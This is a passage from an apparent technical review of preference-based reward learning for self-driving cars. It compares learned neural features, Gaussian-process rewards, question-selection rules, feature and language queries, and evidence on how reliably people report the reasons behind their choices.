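Katz and colleagues also searched 10,000 trajectories for the one that scored highest under each person's reward. With the hand-coded features, these drives were almost identical for everyone except user 13, who had often chosen drives that went backwards and whose top-scoring drive began in reverse. With the learned feature added, the drives differed somewhat between people. All of them stayed on the road and avoided a collision except user 3's, although that person's drive had been ordinary without the learned feature.

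This supports the earlier suspicion that the four features hid differences between people. It is weaker evidence that the new drives suit the people they were made for, because nobody asked the drivers to compare them. The networks also started from random numbers, so two networks fitted to the same person's answers could lead to different drives. Comparing the best drives from one person's five networks would show how much of the variety comes from the drivers.

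The choice of questions also limits the result. The program used only the hand-coded features to construct all 100 questions and the test questions, so the networks learned from drives that a hand-coded reward would produce, and the test covered only such drives. When the planner searches 10,000 trajectories for the highest score, it can select drives unlike any that the person judged.

### What the learned feature measured

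Because the learned feature has only four inputs, an engineer can plot how it changes when one or two of them vary and the others stay fixed. For user 1, the feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight along the road and fell to its lowest value soon after the car turned away. The hand-coded heading feature falls more gradually and scores driving backwards as worse than driving sideways, while the learned feature did not distinguish between the two.

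A plot of the feature over positions on the road showed low values close to the red car and outside the lanes, and the highest values just to the left of the red car. Katz and colleagues interpret this as a preference for keeping up with traffic. The feature therefore combined heading, lane position and collision avoidance in a single number, and for most drivers it also involved speed. No short name fits this combination, although each plot is easy to understand.

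The plot for user 1 was also symmetric, with the feature taking the same value whether the blue car was ahead of the red car or the same distance behind it. This symmetry came from the inputs, because a straight-line distance has no direction. Katz and colleagues trained a new network with an additional input, the gap along the road divided by the difference in speed. The symmetry disappeared, and the feature now favoured being in front. (This ratio is positive both for a car that is ahead and faster and for one that is behind and slower, so it separates front from behind only when combined with speed. The signed gap would have been a simpler input.) The new input did not have the same effect for every driver.

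No amount of training could have broken the symmetry. With a learned feature, the engineer doesn't have to write the formula, but someone still has to choose its inputs. The omission was visible in the plots here, but it would be much harder to spot with hundreds of inputs.

The learned feature can also change what the named weights mean. For some drivers, it favoured turning right, and those drivers' weight on the hand-coded heading feature was high enough to cancel this out. Suppose the heading weight is 0.8 and the learned feature, with a weight of 1, includes −0.5 times the heading feature. The model then scores drives as though the heading weight were 0.3. A passenger who looked at the 0.8 would think heading affected the score far more than it does. The hand-coded features keep their names and formulas, but their weights can only be interpreted together with the network.

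### A reward without a fixed formula

A Gaussian process makes the reward nonlinear without a neural network. Biyik and colleagues use one with named features, such as speed and distance to the other car. They assume only that drives with similar features have similar rewards, so the reward does not have to be a weighted sum of the features.

A function called a kernel measures the similarity. Let a and b be the feature lists of two drives and c that of a fixed reference drive. The kernel is

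k(a, b) = exp(−θ‖a − b‖²) − exp(−θ‖a − c‖² − θ‖b − c‖²)

The first term is 1 for identical drives and falls towards zero as their features differ more, at a rate set by θ. The second term fixes the reward of the reference drive at zero. A fixed point like this is necessary because answers depend only on differences in reward.

Before the person answers any questions, the Gaussian process treats the rewards of all drives as random numbers from a joint normal distribution, with the kernel as their covariance. If two drives have a high covariance, learning that one has a high reward raises the estimate for the other. The choice model is close to the logistic one. The probability that the person picks A is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and variance 2σ² falls below R(A) − R(B). The exact distribution of the rewards after an answer has no convenient formula, so the program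 finds the most probable rewards and fits a normal distribution around them, which is called the Laplace approximation.

The person who prefers 25 m/s to both 20 and 30 shows how this works. Take speed as the only feature, a stationary car as the reference, θ = 0.04 and 2σ² = 1. The two answers then give the following estimates, shown next to the quadratic reward that fits the same answers:

| Speed (m/s) | Quadratic reward, 50v − v² | Gaussian process estimate |
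|---|---|---|
| 20 | 600 | −0.12 |
| 25 | 625 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 600 | −0.12 |
| 40 | 400 | −0.01 |

The Gaussian process finds the peak at 25 m/s without being given a squared term. With several features, the kernel compares whole combinations, so the reward for a short gap can rise with distance from other cars at one speed and fall at another. But unlike the quadratic formula, the Gaussian process does not extend its shape beyond the data. Because 40 m/s is so far from the speeds in the questions, its estimated reward returns almost to zero, which is higher than the estimate for 30 m/s. The uncertainty at 40 m/s is nearly as large as before the first answer, so a planner that accounts for uncertainty can avoid this region, but one that uses only the estimates would choose 40 m/s over 30 m/s.

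Biyik and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator. They used the measurements behind the simulator's four hand-coded features and did not have to tune any formulas. A simulated person answered up to 200 questions according to a known reward, with some noise. When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted new answers better than a linear model, whose accuracy varied widely from run to run. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

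Choosing questions by information gain also beat choosing them at random, but this result depends on the test set. Most randomly generated drives only move slightly forwards and backwards, so the researchers selected a diverse set for testing. They note that with too many test drives, random questions would appear to do as well or better.

In a user study, ten people taught a Fetch robot to play a form of mini-golf. Each user gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward cannot favour a target in the middle, just as it cannot represent the preference for 25 m/s. Users answered 15 questions from each method, plus five random questions used to test the predictions. They then rated each method's best shot on a scale from 1 to 9.

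| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The first method was significantly better than both of the others on each measure (p < 0.05), so fifteen answers from a real person were enough to fit a useful nonlinear reward. But the task was hard for a linear reward because the researchers gave it two features that could not express what most users wanted. They point out that a linear reward could work if it had more features, such as the distance to every target.

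Having only two features also suits a Gaussian process, which works best with few features. Suppose every feature is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and θ is 3. At the average squared distance between two random drives, the first term of the kernel is 0.37 with two features, 0.14 with four and 0.007 with ten. With ten features, an answer about one drive therefore gives almost no information about most others. A smaller θ would let each answer inform predictions about less similar drives, but it would also smooth out the curves the method is meant to capture.

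*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the same work, reports this problem with a simulated swimming robot that had ten features. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process still performed worse than the linear model after 200 questions. In the driving simulator, choosing each question took about 83 seconds, so a person answering 200 questions would spend more than four and a half hours waiting.

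A faster variant in the 2023 paper always includes the drive with the highest current estimated reward and searches only for a drive to compare it with, which takes 0.12 seconds. In the driving simulator, it came close to the best drive sooner than the full method, but the full method did better in the end. The variant suits problems with one fixed situation, such as racing on a known track. A passenger's car keeps meeting new situations, so it needs a reward that ranks many kinds of drives correctly.

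### How many answers a flexible reward needs

Each comparison provides at most one bit, so the 70 training answers in the study by Katz and colleagues provide at most 70 bits. The hand-coded reward has four weights, while the network has 601 parameters: 400 weights from the inputs to the hidden units, 100 offsets, 100 weights to the output and a final offset.

The models differ in how many sets of answers they can reproduce. Seventy questions with two options each have 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, possible sets of answers. By a counting theorem due to Thomas Cover, a linear reward with four weights can match at most 109,620 of them. So if such a reward fits nearly all of a person's answers, that is strong evidence that it captures a real pattern in those answers.

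The network can match practically any set. To see why, leave the hidden units at their random starting values and treat their outputs as 100 features. Each question then has a difference vector of 100 numbers, and 70 such vectors are normally independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In that case, some choice of output weights makes the reward difference positive or negative for each question exactly as required, even if the person answered by tossing a coin. (The hyperbolic tangent does not get in the way, since it is almost a straight line for small values.)

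A perfect fit to the training answers is then no evidence that the network will predict other answers well. In a linear reward, the other 69 answers would outweigh a careless one, but in a network the careless answer can distort the learned feature and change the scores of similar drives. Because of this risk of overfitting, Katz and colleagues judged their networks on held-back answers. Thirty such answers give only a rough estimate of accuracy, with a standard error of about seven percentage points for a network that predicts 80 per cent of choices correctly. Even a network that predicts held-back answers well may depend on the wrong things, a problem called reward misidentification.

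Learning a neural reward is easier than its number of parameters suggests, because training from small random values tends to find fairly smooth functions rather than arbitrary ones. Bıyık and colleagues write in the 2023 paper that neural rewards typically need tens of thousands of comparisons, but Katz and colleagues improved their predictions with 100 per person. Their network had only four inputs, and the hand-coded features already captured much of the relevant information. They suspect that a reward made only of learned features might need too much data.

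Flexible rewards also make active querying harder. To calculate information gain, the program needs samples from its distribution over parameters. A random walk can easily produce these for four weights, but with 601 parameters it has far more directions to explore. The distribution can also have many separate peaks, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the reward. Katz and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their questions before training any network, so no question could target what a network had yet to learn.

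A common workaround is to train several networks from different starting points and ask people about the drives on which the networks' predictions differ. The computation required grows with the number of networks, and the program has to retrain them all as answers arrive.

### Choosing questions by their effect on behaviour

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) choose the question after which they expect the remaining plausible rewards to agree most about behaviour. They question whether to target the parameters themselves, because a question can have high information gain by narrowing down any parameter, including one that affects very few drives.

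The designer supplies a measure f(R, R′) of how well two rewards agree, for example how similarly they rank a sample of drives. For each question and each possible answer, the program computes how the answer would change the probabilities of the candidate rewards. It then averages f over pairs of candidates drawn from the updated distribution and weights the result by how likely the answer is. Ellis and colleagues rearrange the formula so that they can draw one sample of rewards from the current distribution and reweight it, instead of drawing a new sample for every question and answer.

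In a made-up case, a program is unsure whether a passenger is hurried or cautious, and whether they mind the car reversing on the open road. It considers all four combinations equally likely. A hurried and a cautious reward rank 40 per cent of everyday pairs of drives differently, while the attitude to reversing changes the ranking of another 1 per cent. The answer to a question about pace will be right 90 per cent of the time, and the answer to a more clear-cut question about reversing will be right 95 per cent of the time.

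| Question | Information gain | Expected disagreement on everyday drives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 20.5% |
| About reversing | 0.71 bits | 20.1% |
| About pace | 0.53 bits | 7.7% |

Information gain selects the question about reversing, which barely reduces uncertainty about everyday driving. A rule based on agreement selects the question about pace.

Questions are wasted when they distinguish between rewards that disagree about drives the person could be shown but agree about the drives the car will choose between. A system that learns in a simulator and drives on real roads can have this problem, because the available drives may differ between the two. Duplicate parameter settings do not waste questions by themselves. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units predict the same answer to every question, so the difference between them gives the system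 no reason to prefer one question over another.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers on an artificial problem with 15 features, a robot arm that feeds a patient, and a task about writing quality. In each test, the program learned the reward from questions about one setting and had to use it in another, such as a different make of arm. The new rule beat information gain in all three, by up to 85 per cent. None of the tests involved driving, and Ellis and colleagues leave the extension to deep networks for future work.

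For a car, much would depend on the sample of drives used to measure agreement. If the sample mirrors everyday traffic, the rule will skip questions about emergencies for the same reason it skips questions about reversing. A designer would have to add rare but dangerous situations deliberately.

### Searching a small part of the network

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) keeps information gain but shrinks the parameter space. It builds on earlier evidence that a network can often solve a task even when training is confined to a small subspace, a limited set of directions in which the parameters can move together.

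Their program first trains a network on eight answers for 420 steps and records how the parameters change. It discards the first 20 steps, keeps every second one after that, and extracts 200 main directions of change from the resulting 200 snapshots. From then on, the parameters can move only along those directions:

parameters = final values from the first training + A·z

The matrix A contains the directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers. The program keeps a normal distribution over z alone, which greatly reduces the size of the covariance matrix because the matrix needs an entry for every pair of numbers. A network of the kind Zhou and Biyik use, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has 5,377 parameters if it has 17 inputs. Its full covariance matrix would have about 29 million entries, compared with 40,000 for z.

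After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the distribution. It approximates the curved choice formula with a straight line near the current estimate, which keeps the distribution normal and reduces the update to a few matrix operations. The program uses each answer once, without retraining on earlier ones. To choose the next question, it draws 100 samples of z, turns each into a full network and compares their predictions.

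Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand twirling a pen and navigation through mazes. Simulated people answered eight initial questions and then 60 more. On average across the tasks, the method learned significantly faster than a five-network ensemble and two other standard methods, and about as fast as the strongest competitor, which samples the parameters of only the last layer. The method took 12 minutes, while that competitor took 780.

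With the subspace method, chosen questions did not significantly beat random ones (p = 0.077), whereas they helped the ensemble a great deal (p < 0.001). The subspace method's advantage over the ensemble therefore seems to come from how the program represents and updates the reward rather than from better questions. Sixty-eight answers cannot determine 200 numbers, so the result depends on the assumptions built into the filter, and Zhou and Biyik found the filter's performance sensitive to the noise levels they set.

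When Zhou and Biyik used comparisons from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted the workers' answers well. They attribute this to disagreement between the workers, since their method assumes a single person's preferences. That assumption suits a car learning from one passenger, but they did not test the method on driving.

### From recorded driving to planners in 2026

Recorded driving can avoid the one-bit limit. If a driver's path is the best of 1,000 candidates, identifying it conveys up to ten bits, and a car can record paths all day without asking the driver anything. Early research on reward learning mostly used such demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed a reward linear in known features. Deep inverse reinforcement learning replaces that weighted sum with a neural network, as Finn, Levine and Abbeel did for robots in *Guided Cost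 Learning* (2016). Recorded driving supplies the data that a flexible reward needs, but the learned reward reflects how people drive. In the simulator study by Basu, Yang and colleagues, participants often did not want to be driven the way they drove.

Some recent planners combine recorded driving with scores from written rules. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, describe one that takes in camera images, adjusts a set of typical trajectories to fit the scene and scores each of them. A network predicts how closely a trajectory resembles human driving, along with five named scores: avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. The planner combines them as

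R = ω₁ log(human likeness) + ω₂ log(no collision) + ω₃ log(drivable area) + ω₄ log((5·progress + 5·time to collision + 2·comfort) / 12)

The logarithms keep good scores from making up for a very bad one. If all the weights ω are 1, a drivable-area score of 0.01 subtracts 4.6 points, while doubling the combined score for progress, time to collision and comfort adds only 0.7.

A large network estimates the values in this reward from images, and a passenger can't check how it arrived at them, even though the names make the reward look much like a hand-coded one. In a second stage of training, the planner learns from examples of desirable and undesirable trajectories. To label these, Chen and colleagues take the quarter of the candidate trajectories closest to what the human driver did, and call those with a reward above −0.6 desirable and those below −1.0 undesirable. The "preferences" in this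 stage therefore come from the rules and the recorded driving, not from people labelling or comparing drives. Other planners do use human judgements. Chen and colleagues mention TrajHF, which adjusts a trajectory generator to human driving preferences.

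## Why interpretable features help people teach the car

Comparisons supply little information, and recorded driving may show a style the passenger does not want. Passengers can often also explain why they prefer one drive to another, for example because it left more room or braked more gently. A program can learn most directly from that explanation if its reward function has a feature for room or braking, and if that feature measures what the passenger means.

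### Asking which feature mattered

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan follow each comparison query with a feature query, which asks which feature was most responsible for the preference. The person picks one feature from the list that the reward function uses. The program assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

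P(person names feature f) = exp(β·w_f·|Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|) / Σᵢ exp(β·wᵢ·|Φᵢ(A) − Φᵢ(B)|)

The sum is over all the features, and a higher β again means more reliable answers. The formula makes sense only if no weight is negative, because a feature with a large negative weight would get a low probability even if it mattered a lot.

The earlier worked example, with smoothness as a third feature, shows what the answer adds. Drive A, the close pass, scores 0.2 on smoothness, and drive B scores 0.8. The program starts with three equally likely sets of weights, with β = 1. The person chooses drive B and names clearance as the reason.

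| Candidate weights (pace, clearance, smoothness) | P(chooses B) | After the choice | P(names clearance) | After the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried (3, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Cautious (1, 3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Comfort-loving (1, 1, 3) | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Drive B is better than drive A by 0.6 on both clearance and smoothness, so the cautious passenger and the comfort-loving one would both choose it. Their reasons would distinguish them. Another comparison could too, but only if one drive had better clearance and the other was smoother.

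The model assumes that the choice and the reason are independent once the weights are known, so a person can misjudge the comparison and still name the right feature. Under this assumption, pace also counts as a possible reason for choosing drive B, even though drive B is worse on pace. The paper mentions a stricter alternative that would count only features that favour the chosen drive.

Choosing one of seven features provides at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information, while a comparison provides at most 1 bit. Real answers provide much less. In the worked example, the expected information gain is 0.12 bits from the comparison alone and 0.20 bits from the feature query alone, although the query's three possible answers could in principle provide 1.6 bits.

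### Simulated drivers and ten students

The researchers first tested feature queries on simulated people with 20 different sets of true weights, who answered up to 40 questions about driving. When the simulated people answered perfectly, adding feature queries significantly raised the probability that the program assigned to the true weights. It also reduced regret, the reward a person loses when the car follows the learned weights instead of their true ones. Feature queries still helped when the simulated people made mistakes at rates estimated from a small pilot with real users.

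The program also worked when its assumptions about those mistakes were wrong. Its performance rose with the quality of the simulated people's reasons, from about the level of comparisons alone when the reasons were random to the level of flawless feature answers when they were perfect. Random reasons therefore did little harm, at least in these runs, where the simulated people never made a mistake in the comparisons themselves.

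In another simulation, which used one set of true weights, people could say "I don't know" when all the features seemed about equally responsible. After 40 questions, the total probability of weights close to the true ones was 0.8, compared with 0.6 when people had to name a feature. But when the program accounted for likely "I don't know" answers in choosing its questions, the figure fell to 0.23, and the program learned about as little as it would have from comparisons alone.

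This surprised the researchers, who suspect that a better model of people interacts badly with volume removal, the rule the program used to select questions. Their suspicion is plausible because volume removal is known to tend to select uninformative questions. They mention information gain as an alternative but did not test it here.

Ten students, all with at least a year of driving experience, then taught the simulated car their own preferences. Each answered 20 comparison queries without feature queries and 20 with feature queries, which they could skip when unsure. The program learned one reward from each set. In ten new traffic situations, the students compared the best drive under each reward and chose the drive from the reward learned with feature queries 74 per cent of the time. They also rated that drive significantly higher on how much they would like to ride in it and how well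 it combined safety and efficiency.

People got the same number of questions under both methods, but they had to give two answers to each question that included a feature query. The study therefore shows that reasons add useful information to a comparison, but not whether a reason is more useful than a second comparison that takes the same time to answer.

In the pilot, people also seemed more consistent when they had to give reasons. The researchers estimated how closely people's choices followed their preferences, using a number like the β in the choice model. They got 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with feature queries. If one drive's reward is higher by 0.5, a person would choose it 69 per cent of the time at the first value and 94 per cent at the second.

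Thinking about reasons may have helped, and most users believed it did. But with feature queries, the program also tended to show pairs of drives that differed on only a few features, which are easier to compare. Showing the same pairs with and without the feature query would separate the two explanations.

As the paper notes, all of this depends on an engineer being able to explain the features to users. Students could answer questions about speed or the distance to other cars, but they could hardly have said whether the learned feature that Katz and colleagues added was responsible, because it had no short name.

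### Preferences about single features

A feature query identifies the most important feature but not which value of it the person likes. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask about each feature separately. In their main example, mushroom picking, a person says which of two mushrooms they prefer, then which one's colour they prefer, which one's size, and so on. In a car, the passenger would say whether they prefer the speed of drive A or drive B, then compare the gap and the smoothness in the same way.

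These questions work only if a person's preference about each feature doesn't depend on the others, and in driving it often does. A passenger may like a speed of 30 m/s with a long gap but dislike it with a short one, so "whose speed do you prefer?" has no single answer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the general problem with the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

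They also ask people to describe what mattered and treat every feature left out of the description as irrelevant to that choice. Suppose a passenger chooses drive B over drive A and mentions only the extra room. The program copies the pair, swaps the two pace values in the copy, and assumes the passenger would still choose drive B. Drive B is 0.4 worse on pace in the original pair and 0.4 better in the copy, so together the two pairs pull the weight on pace towards zero.

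The same effect kept a linear reward from capturing the preference for 25 m/s, but here it is useful. The program can exchange any combination of the unmentioned features, so if a person mentions one of six features, that answer produces up to 31 extra pairs. However, the method depends heavily on what people leave out. A passenger who cares about clearance three times as much as pace might mention only clearance every time, and the program would then learn that pace hardly matters to them.

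Peng and colleagues tested the approach in three ways:

- Simulated people with perfect knowledge of their preferences answered questions about mushrooms with six features. Combining feature preferences with descriptions needed the fewest comparisons, and helped most when only one feature mattered.
- For a flight-booking task with eight features, the researchers used descriptions that real people had written, such as a wish for long stops but few of them. The language model GPT-4 worked out which features each description mentioned. The combined method again learned faster than comparisons alone.
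- In a study of the mushroom task, 36 online participants answered 30 questions each, with 12 people for each type of question. The combined method again did best, especially when few features mattered.

People who had to state a preference about every feature took longer and found the task harder than those who only compared mushrooms. The group that also wrote descriptions was not significantly slower than the comparison-only group and did not find the task significantly harder. This is a little odd because, according to the paper, they answered the feature questions too. Each group had only 12 people, so individual differences may explain the result.

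The participants were also teaching assigned preferences rather than their own. The researchers gave them scoring rules and trained them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so they knew exactly which features counted. A passenger may not know exactly which features shape their own driving preferences.

### Correcting the car in words

Passengers may prefer to react while the car is driving rather than answer questions beforehand. If someone turns the wheel to keep away from a traffic cone, the car also moves away from the centre of its lane. A program that learns only from the steering infers both that the person wants more distance from cones and that they care less about lane keeping. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also uses what the person says while steering to separate these two preferences.

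A language model reads the remark together with a description of the scene and the effect of the correction. It identifies the features that the remark concerns, suggests how much to change their weights, and estimates how certain it is. The program then updates the weight on each feature i:

change in wᵢ = (sᵢ·ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (sᵢ/vᵢ + 1)

ΔΦᵢ is the amount by which the correction changed the feature, and μᵢ is the change in weight the language model suggests. The uncertainty in that suggestion is sᵢ, which is large when the remark is vague, so the program relies more on the movement. vᵢ sets how freely the weight can change, and it is very small for features the remark is not about.

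In a made-up case, the correction raises the cone-distance score by 0.5 and lowers the lane-keeping score by 0.4. The value of v is 1 for features the remark concerns and 0.01 for others. For the cone, the specific remark has s = 0.1 and μ = 1, while the vague one has s = 10 and μ = 0.2. For lane keeping, both remarks have s = 10 and μ = 0.

| What the program receives | Change in cone weight | Change in lane weight |
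|---|---|---|
| The correction alone | +0.50 | −0.40 |
| The correction and "stay away from the cones" | +0.95 | −0.004 |
| The correction and "careful!" | +0.47 | −0.36 |

"Careful!" could refer to either feature, so the program learns almost the same thing as it would from the correction alone. Naming the cones almost entirely prevents the false conclusion about lane keeping.

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP on simulated people in four driving scenes with cones, puddles and other cars. In the scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with corrections alone and 0.08 with QuickLAP. A version that used the remark only to identify the relevant features reached 0.30. Identifying the features therefore helped, but much of the benefit came from the language model's suggestions about how to change the weights.

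The simulation made those suggestions easy because the simulated remarks closely matched the car's features. A version that updated the weights from language alone did about as well as the full method, although its language model still received a description of the physical correction. In a pilot with 12 expert users and a robot arm, the two versions also had similar errors, both lower than with corrections alone.

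Fifteen non-experts then used a real steering wheel to teach a simulated car. The full method had a significantly lower error than either corrections alone (p = 0.040) or language alone (p = 0.015), and participants ranked it above both. They rated it as more understandable than corrections alone but not significantly easier to use. Combining speech with physical corrections helps because each can make up for flaws in the other. Some participants spoke indirectly and asked the car to move to the right lane, although it had no matching feature. Another told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it.

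Even so, the participants taught a behaviour that the researchers had just shown them. The study therefore measures how well people can convey a known goal, which is easier than working out how they would like a car to drive. Recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark also took about three to six seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels roughly 80 to 180 metres. That is fast enough to learn a preference but too slow to change the manoeuvre that prompted the remark.

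### Telling the person what to attend to

A program can also use feature names to describe what information is still missing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has already learned from imperfect demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee might keep the cup well away from a laptop but mostly ignore how close it comes to people. An earlier method by Merker and colleagues identifies such poorly taught features from patterns in the demonstrations, and a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task.

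The robot then revises its distribution over the weights. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, so choosing questions by information gain leads to comparisons about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

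In tests with simulated people and two robot-arm tasks, revising the distribution improved the reward of the robot's preferred movements by an average of 13.0 per cent over standard active querying after five questions, and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in one configuration, where the demonstrations had not accounted for either the distance to a person or the direction a utensil pointed.

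Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people each answered ten questions per task about the arm carrying coffee, with the revised distribution, the explanation, both, or neither. Each change significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001). The two had similar effects on their own and a larger effect together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

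These are large effects for a small study, but the conditions were favourable. A simulated teacher supplied the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers gave the program the correct list of poorly taught features. They also told participants the four goals of the task. In the simulations, where the program had to identify the poorly taught features itself, it sometimes misclassified a well-taught feature and discarded useful information.

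Explanations also had a drawback. In Merker and colleagues' model, a person who focuses on one feature answers as if the others did not exist, so the answer gives no information about trade-offs. In the two-feature version of drives A and B, the hurried passenger would normally choose the roomier drive B with a probability of 0.35, and the cautious passenger with a probability of 0.80. If both attend only to clearance, these probabilities rise to 0.65 and 0.86, and the program learns much less from the choice about which passenger it has.

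The same problem appeared in the simulations when only one feature was poorly taught. Explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. Some participants in the study also noticed the difficulty. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. Participants did not significantly prefer having explanations.

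The method could work in a car because it needs only a linear reward, named features and some earlier teaching. A car that had learned from drives on empty roads could report that its estimate of how much room to leave cyclists was uncertain, then offer drives that differed mainly in that distance. But Merker and colleagues tested the method with few features and say it still needs testing with dynamic objects. A passenger would also have no list of goals to consult. After a few questions about room for cyclists, the car would need to ask about room and journey time together, because the passenger's preference depends on how they balance the two.

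### Reasons for a neural reward

A neural network could learn from people's reasons without interpretable features if a reason is just a label that a person attaches to a choice. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) tried this in an off-road navigation simulator. People compared pairs of routes in 350 questions and ticked reasons for each choice, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness.

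The network computes a hidden layer from measurements such as progress and distance to obstacles. One output predicts the reward from this layer, and another predicts which reasons the person ticked. Training improves both predictions at once, so the reasons can influence the reward through the hidden layer. The researchers also tried regularisation, which penalises rewards that are very large or change abruptly from moment to moment. It requires no extra answers from people.

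They then trained navigation programs on a mixture of a standard task reward and the learned reward. Three people compared the resulting routes without knowing which program had produced each one. The table shows the average percentage of comparisons in which they favoured each version, at two strengths of the learned reward.

| What the network learned from | Weaker learned reward | Stronger learned reward |
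|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| Choices and reasons | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| Choices with regularisation | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| Choices and reasons with regularisation | 67.2 | 80.0 |

Reasons helped a great deal compared with learning from choices alone. But regularisation helped at least as much, and in the raters' judgement, adding reasons to it brought no further improvement. Adding reasons raised the rate of reaching the goal without a collision from 75.0 to 78.3 per cent with weaker regularisation, but lowered it from 81.7 to 73.3 per cent with stronger regularisation. Reasons may therefore have helped mainly by discouraging the network from fitting accidental patterns, which a simple penalty can do with less effort.

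The network's design does not guarantee that reasons make the reward more interpretable, although Nayak and colleagues write that they do. Its two outputs, the reward and the predicted reasons, share a hidden layer but can use different parts of it. The network might correctly predict that a person will tick "safe clearance" while computing a reward that depends mostly on path length. In a linear reward, a feature answer directly changes the estimated weight on clearance, which anyone can then check. To test the neural version, an engineer could vary only a route's clearance and see whether the reward changes as the predicted reasons imply.

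Reason labels have an advantage over hand-coded features because nobody has to write a formula for them. People can tick "predictable" even if no engineer knows how to calculate predictability. But people still have to understand the labels, so even a black-box reward needs an interpretable vocabulary to learn from them.

### When people give the wrong reason

All of these methods depend on people knowing why they prefer something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they explained their choices by nonexistent differences between the pairs.

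People can even explain choices they never made. In the first experiment on this effect, known as choice blindness, researchers asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the picture they had not chosen. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with details that appeared only in the picture they had been handed.

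Wu found much the same with 50 online participants who compared chatbot answers. They failed to report 91 per cent of 200 swaps. Some of their explanations fitted the swapped answer, some fitted their original choice, and others were too vague to tell which they fitted. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents pupil measurements as evidence that people detect some swaps without reporting them.

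So a convincing reason is poor evidence that a person has identified the real cause of their choice. But unlike feature queries, these experiments involved trickery or identical options. People do better under more ordinary conditions. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weights people said they gave to different attributes with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across its studies, which suggests that stated reasons are useful but imperfect. None of this work concerned driving.

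Wrong reasons do more damage when the errors follow a pattern. The β in the feature model allows for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. But suppose a comfort-loving passenger always names clearance, because clearance is easier to see than smooth braking. In the three-feature example, each such answer multiplies the odds of the cautious weights over the comfort-loving ones by 3.3. After five answers, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favor of the cautious weights, which are wrong for this passenger.

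Comparisons can expose the error. Suppose two drives are equal on pace, but one is 0.6 better on smoothness and 0.6 worse on clearance. If the person chooses the smoother drive, the ratio shifts back by the same factor of 3.3. A cautious designer would therefore also fit the weights to the comparisons alone and check whether the results match the stated reasons. If they repeatedly don't match, the program should give the reasons less influence.

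The study of ten students is the best evidence here that reasons help people teach a car their own preferences, because in the user studies by Peng, Abi Nader, Merker and their colleagues, the researchers gave participants their goals. But the result has another possible explanation. Wu describes earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices changed their later ones, so giving a reason may also shape a preference. A student who has said several times that clearance matters may then choose drives with more clearance, and so appear consistent and approve of the learned reward. Repeating the test some days later, preferably with the student as a passenger, would show whether the preference lasted.

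The list of features can also mislead people. The passenger from the earlier example who is nervous around lorries may find no feature for them and choose "distance to other cars", which teaches the program the same false preference even faster than comparisons alone. Answering "I don't know" doesn't help, since the passenger does know the reason. Speaking freely helps only partly, because QuickLAP still has to translate each remark into a fixed set of features. If people could choose "something else" and say what they meant, the engineer would at least learn that a feature is missing.

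## Reward models built to be both flexible and interpretable

When a passenger reports that the car has no feature for lorries, an engineer can write one by hand, or a network can learn one from the passenger's choices. In Katz and colleagues' mixed model, however, the learned feature had no short name. Other designs let a program fit the feature's formula while tying its meaning to something a person can check, such as a demonstration, a rule, a label or a line of code.

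### Teaching one feature at a time

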